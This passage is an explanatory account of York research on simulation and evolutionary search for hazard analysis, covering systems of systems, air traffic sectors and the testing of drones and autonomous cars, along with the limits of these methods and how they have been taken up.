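Ghetiu, Polack and Bown (2010) described a related problem in agent-based research, where errors or flawed designs hidden in the software can bias the results. They proposed that researchers set out a structured argument for a simulation's validity, much as safety engineers do for a system. Critics could then see which assumptions the results depend on, although those assumptions might still be wrong.

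Conventional methods do not guarantee a complete list of hazards either. Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly concluded that confidence in completeness would have to come from a theory of when it is reasonable to believe a hazard analysis is complete, not from observation. They did not claim to have such a theory.

### Convincing pictures and convincing explanations

Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly worried that a highly detailed model, especially one with an attractive animation, might persuade people that a system has no hazards because none has appeared on screen. An engineer who had watched thousands of simulated missions without a helicopter collision might stop worrying about collisions, even if the model included none of the failures that would cause one.

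They answered that an analysis should give confidence only in proportion to its adequacy. This principle is sound but hard to follow when nobody can measure adequacy. A practical precaution would be to list, next to the results, the deviations and vignettes that the team left out.

The tracing tool brings a similar risk, because an analyst who uses it to find one plausible explanation for an accident may stop looking for others. The three authors raised this concern but offered no remedy. Analysts could guard against it by removing the supposed cause and running the same vignette again. If the accident still happens, the explanation is wrong or at least incomplete. For the accident involving the gun and helicopter 1, this would have meant giving another drone part of drone 4's search area and checking whether the accident still happened.

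This leaves people with a lot to do. In August 2006 Alexander and Kelly presented *Can we Remove the Human from Hazard Analysis?*, and the procedure the York group published a month later still needed people. The program helped by directing them to a few runs worth watching.

Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly described this as reducing a huge space of possibilities to one that people could analyse by hand. They called this use of simulation "weak prediction", a term from a RAND report by Dewar and colleagues (1996). Engineers must then confirm a hazard by conventional methods. Those methods had failed to find the hazard, but checking one proposed sequence of events is much easier than searching for it among a quarter of a million combinations.

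### Using simulation in a safety case

Missing some hazards does little harm when engineers use a simulation to search for them, but it can be serious when the simulation is used as evidence in a safety case. Suppose a system has ten hazards and a simulation reveals three. Engineers looking for problems now have three to fix, and are no worse off for the seven it missed, provided they keep looking. But if the developer cites the simulation as evidence that there are only three hazards, a regulator may approve a system with seven that nobody has dealt with.

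Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly therefore wrote in a September 2008 workshop paper that anyone using simulation to support a safety argument directly must "aim higher" than the York work had, particularly in gaining confidence in the results. Alexander and Kelly had presented a separate paper on the subject, *Simulation and Prediction in Safety Case Evidence*, a month earlier.

The 2008 account illustrates how simulation might contribute to a safety argument, using four kinds of evidence that the artificial platelets will not harm the kidneys. In this sample argument, theory predicts that the platelets will interact with the kidney's membrane just as natural platelets do, a detailed simulation shows no worrying interaction, animal tests reveal no damage, and patients in clinical trials show no symptoms. If the simulation were wrong, the animal tests and clinical trials might still reveal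 the danger.

It is hard to say how much confidence such a combination justifies. The authors cite work by Littlewood and Wright showing that adding a different kind of evidence does not always strengthen a claim, although engineers generally assume it does. They also discuss a scheme by Weaver that gives each claim an assurance level from 1 to 4 and combines the levels as the argument builds up, but they object that nobody can say what a level of 2, for example, means about the actual system. The problem is harder for a military unit because its developer cannot run the equivalent of a clinical trial for every arrangement of vehicles that might meet on a battlefield.

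## What became of the work after the thesis?

Alexander and Kelly published a journal version of the research, *Supporting systems of systems hazard analysis using multi-agent simulation*, in *Safety Science* in January 2013, more than five years after the thesis. Alexander's list of publications shows that by then he had already co-written a paper questioning whether the idea of a system of systems was useful to hazard analysts, and had begun to choose simulation runs differently.

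### Does the label help?

Some safety researchers objected to the distinction between large integrated systems and "true" systems of systems. They pointed out that all safety analysis should consider people and organisations as well as equipment, and saw no advantage in separate methods for one class of system. In their 2011 paper, Rae and Alexander said the critics were right to question the distinction, but thought part of it worth keeping. They identified circumstances in which existing techniques, including those designed for people and equipment together, are unreliable at finding certain types of hazard. These circumstances arise in only some of the systems called systems of systems.

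Rae and Alexander judged the concept by its usefulness. They claimed that recognising the difficult circumstances would help organisations that run several equipment programmes whose products interact, such as a defence ministry that buys drones and guns under separate contracts. But they warned that applying new techniques broadly, without knowing where they work best, would be counterproductive. They recommended cautious investment, with a strong focus on measuring the techniques' costs and benefits.

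This narrows the case for the thesis's method. Alexander had justified simulation by the features of systems of systems, such as mobile components and ad hoc communication. Under the 2011 argument, an analyst who found those features would still have to ask whether conventional techniques were likely to miss anything. Two drones and a gun crew with one fixed procedure might fit the definition, yet a HAZOP team could probably analyse them adequately. The recommendation to measure costs and benefits also calls for figures that the York case studies had lacked.

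### Assessing risk during an operation

Alexander and Kelly's next project, with Jonathan Aitken, concerned systems already in use. In *A case for dynamic risk assessment in NEC systems of systems*, Aitken, Alexander and Kelly (2010) proposed assessing risk as circumstances change. Network-enabled capability (NEC) is the British term for much the same idea as network-centric warfare.

The same researchers followed this with a modelling technique, described in *A risk modelling approach for a Communicating System of Systems* (Aitken, Alexander and Kelly, 2011). They started from a MODAF model, as Alexander had in his doctoral work, but used it to build a structure for analysing risk instead of a set of simulation runs with different deviations. As of January 2011, they planned to create a prototype tool that would eventually give an operator in the field a live picture of safety concerns,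 according to the University of York's *Establishing a Risk Modelling Approach for Communicating SoS* (2011).

Such a tool would serve a different purpose from the thesis's simulations. It could warn a commander that a known danger had become more likely, but somebody would first have to identify the danger and put it in the model.

### Searching an air sector

The clearest successor to the thesis was ASHiCS (Automating the Search for Hazards in Complex Systems), a 23-month project at York that Alexander managed and Kester Clegg worked on. It was part of the long-term research programme of SESAR, the European effort to modernise air traffic management. According to the University of York's *Final Project Report* (2013), the project built on the university's many years of research into simulation for hazard analysis and into heuristic search, which uses the results of earlier trials to decide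 what to try next.

The thesis's simulation engine had chosen its runs in advance, by multiplying the probabilities of deviations. In *ASHiCS*, Clegg and Alexander (2011) proposed evolutionary search instead. A program runs a batch of scenarios, scores each for how dangerous it was, makes slightly altered copies of the most dangerous ones, and repeats.

Clegg and Alexander described the main experiment a year later, in *Searching air sectors for risk*. They used RAMS Plus, a commercial air traffic simulator, to model one controller handling 20 aircraft that entered a sector over an hour. The two main routes crossed in the middle of the sector, but one was at 33,000 feet and the other at 19,000, so their traffic did not normally conflict. Three minor routes at 23,000 feet carried about a quarter of the aircraft on the five routes.

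In every scenario, one aircraft on the highest route lost cabin pressure and made an emergency descent to 10,000 feet, sometimes through the traffic below. The score combined several measures of risk, including the controller's workload and lost separation between aircraft. The researchers fixed the type of failure and varied the traffic around it, whereas in the 2006 study they had used one vignette and varied the failures.

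Each generation contained 100 scenarios. The program took the 20 with the highest scores and made three altered copies of each, changing only when aircraft entered the sector. It generated the other 40 at random, in case the search had started in an unpromising place.

At first the evolutionary part hardly helped. Even after hundreds of generations, a new random scenario could beat the best evolved one. Clegg and Alexander traced the problem to the size of the changes. When the program could shift an entry time by up to 300 seconds, the altered copies of a good scenario were usually much worse. With a limit of 30 seconds, the scores rose gradually to a higher level. By the end, almost none of the ten best scenarios in a generation came from the random group.

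The limit mattered because an aircraft flying at 300 knots covers 25 nautical miles in five minutes, five times the minimum separation that the controller had to maintain. A shift of that size can easily remove the conflict that made a scenario dangerous. In 30 seconds, the same aircraft covers only 2.5 nautical miles.

Clegg and Alexander also ran a million random scenarios, which took about 165 hours. The best of these scored only about as high as the evolutionary search did after 150 generations, or 15,000 simulations, which would take about two and a half hours at the same speed. The search then went on to find more dangerous scenarios. This is good evidence that the search raised the score efficiently, though an analyst would still have to decide whether the highest-scoring scenarios were the ones that mattered for safety.

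The researchers were less successful at explaining what made a scenario dangerous. They expected the damaged aircraft to cause more trouble if it entered the sector neither very early nor very late, and if its emergency began near the main route below. They examined the 51 random scenarios that scored over 800 and found only weak signs of either pattern. The score had a correlation of 0.11 with the entry time and −0.03 with the position of the emergency along the route.

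These correlations were a poor test of what Clegg and Alexander expected, which was a hump, with less risk at both ends and more in the middle. A correlation coefficient measures how closely the data follow a straight line, so even a perfect hump can have a correlation of zero. They also used 131 scenarios to try linear models based on when other aircraft entered relative to the damaged one, but found only a weak relationship. They suspected that these models did not capture the effect of several aircraft bunching together. A decision tree like those in the 2006 study can represent both humps and combinations of variables, but they do not report trying one.

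The University of York team made more progress by studying one dangerous scenario closely. In the final version of the experiment, which added a storm moving across the sector, they generated 5,000 close variants of the highest-scoring scenario from one search. Most scored far lower than the original, but three scored higher, so the search had not found the worst case. The team found that small differences in the entry times of three of the 20 aircraft accounted for all the reported conflicts, which gave an analyst something specific to investigate.

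The team hoped that this sampling would help analysts estimate how often a dangerous situation might occur. The sampling gives only the frequency among the variants that the program generated. To estimate the probability in real traffic, an analyst would also need to know how often real traffic resembles the original scenario, how entry times vary in practice and how often an aircraft loses cabin pressure.

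In 2011 Clegg and Alexander planned to use the ASHiCS project to study what happens when systems share corrupt, inaccurate or delayed data. But simulating the airspace took so much effort that the team could not examine problems in networked computers, such as the false entries in a shared picture that had first made systems of systems seem so difficult.

The team had also expected to find new kinds of hazard and to "know them when we saw them". In its final report, the team recommended that future university projects look for known problems, such as faults that researchers had planted in a simulation. Researchers can measure what share of planted faults a method finds, but they can't do this for the undiscovered hazards in an air sector because nobody knows how many there are. The team would search for unexpected problems only as part of developing a real system.

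### Testing single vehicles

By 2013 the York team had decided that large-scale hazard analysis was very difficult to study. Testing the controller of a single vehicle seemed much easier to study, and it would be easier to plant faults and understand their effects. The team left open the possibility of returning to the larger problem if the new work succeeded.

Alexander was by then turning to autonomous vehicles. With Xueyi Zou and John McDermid, he used evolutionary search to test software meant to stop drones from colliding with other aircraft. The search again used feedback from earlier runs, instead of a fixed list of deviations, to look for encounters that the software handled badly. The three extended the approach to conflicts among several drones in *Testing Method for Multi-UAV Conflict Resolution* (2016).

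In another 2016 paper, Zou, Alexander and McDermid considered ACAS X, a new generation of collision avoidance system. Its developers specify a probabilistic model and a set of preferences, from which a computer generates the avoidance rules. Zou and his colleagues thought this could make development faster and flying safer, but that it made the system harder to validate. They proposed using a genetic algorithm to help with validation.

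Zou's PhD thesis, *Supporting Validation of UAV Sense-and-Avoid Algorithms* (2016), is less closely connected to Alexander's thesis than ASHiCS is. Zou wrote that the approach built on search-based software testing. Alexander was involved in Zou's research, which also used agent-based simulation, but Zou was testing a particular piece of software, whereas Alexander had wanted to discover what could go wrong in a whole network.

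In *Situation coverage*, Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) took a different approach to choosing tests, asking how a tester could tell whether a robot had faced a wide enough range of circumstances. Programmers already measure how much of a program's code their tests run. But a robot's tests could run every line of its code and still never include snow, if nobody had written code for snow. In one of their imagined examples, a delivery robot swerves off the road to avoid a crash and skids across snowy grass towards a crowd of children.

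Situation coverage measures how many relevant circumstances the tests include. A tester might list types of road user, weather and terrain, then require at least one test for each item or for each pair of items. Alexander and his colleagues called this the macro level. At the micro level, the tester watches the simulation and records what happens, such as the robot overtaking a parked car. The distinction matters because a car can be on the map without the robot ever going near it.

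Testers could also use probability, as Alexander had in the thesis, for example by attempting every situation with an estimated probability of at least one in a million. But situation coverage relies on the assumption that the robot will behave the same way, or at least fail the same way, in situations the tester treats as equivalent. If a robot can handle dry snow but not wet snow, a single test labelled "snow" may give false confidence. Alexander and colleagues said that testers needed a theory to justify such groupings, and that nobody should rely on situation coverage alone.

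They expected experiments to show that situation coverage was a cost-effective way to find faults, but the results so far are disappointing. Hawkins and Alexander planted faults in a simple simulated car and compared situation coverage with random testing (*Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, 2019). The two performed similarly, with a very slight advantage for situation coverage. Proma and Alexander ran a similar comparison at a simulated road junction under varied environmental conditions and found no advantage for situation coverage (*Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, 2023).

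Proma and Alexander limited their conclusion to the version they had tested, and a better choice of situations might give better results. The evolutionary search in ASHiCS used the results of each run to find dangerous conditions, whereas a simple coverage measure counts a harmless encounter and a near miss equally. That could explain why ASHiCS easily beat random sampling and the coverage-based method did not, although the experiments involved different systems and measured success differently.

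Alexander has continued with the idea. In *SCALOFT*, Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025) applied it to an autonomous drone in a mine, combining varied test cases with a monitor that detects the drone's safety violations as they happen.

### Use by other people

Other researchers have cited the 2013 journal paper, including in a 2014 *Safety Science* review of ten challenges in system-of-systems safety. Citations alone do not show that anyone used the method. Human factors researchers, for example, have cited the paper for the general point that systems of people and machines are hard to manage and assess, a point that does not depend on simulation.

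Other researchers also developed similar ideas in different ways. Downes (2013), in *An investigation into hazard-centric analysis of complex autonomous systems*, proposed improving a conventional HAZOP with simulation. Monte Carlo runs would update a Bayesian model of how causes lead to effects, and the HAZOP team could use the results. This resembles Alexander's aim of helping people trace consequences, but it isn't evidence that one thesis influenced the other. Clegg and Alexander also acknowledged a team at the University of New South Wales that had used a genetic algorithm to find controllers' actions that raised the risk of a mid-air collision. That work was very similar to ASHiCS, but it used a different simulator and did not appear to measure the controller's workload from resolving conflicts.

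None of these publications reports that a manufacturer, military force or air traffic authority adopted the thesis's method. One of Alexander's two doctoral case studies came from industry, but this doesn't show that industry used the method to develop a system. The ASHiCS project had a simulator developed in association with EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, which also gave the University of York team access to experts. The team found that these experts had little incentive to help, because they had to give up their own time or neglect their normal work. At the end of the project the team recorded no demonstrations, and its only plans for exploiting the results were to seek funds for more research.
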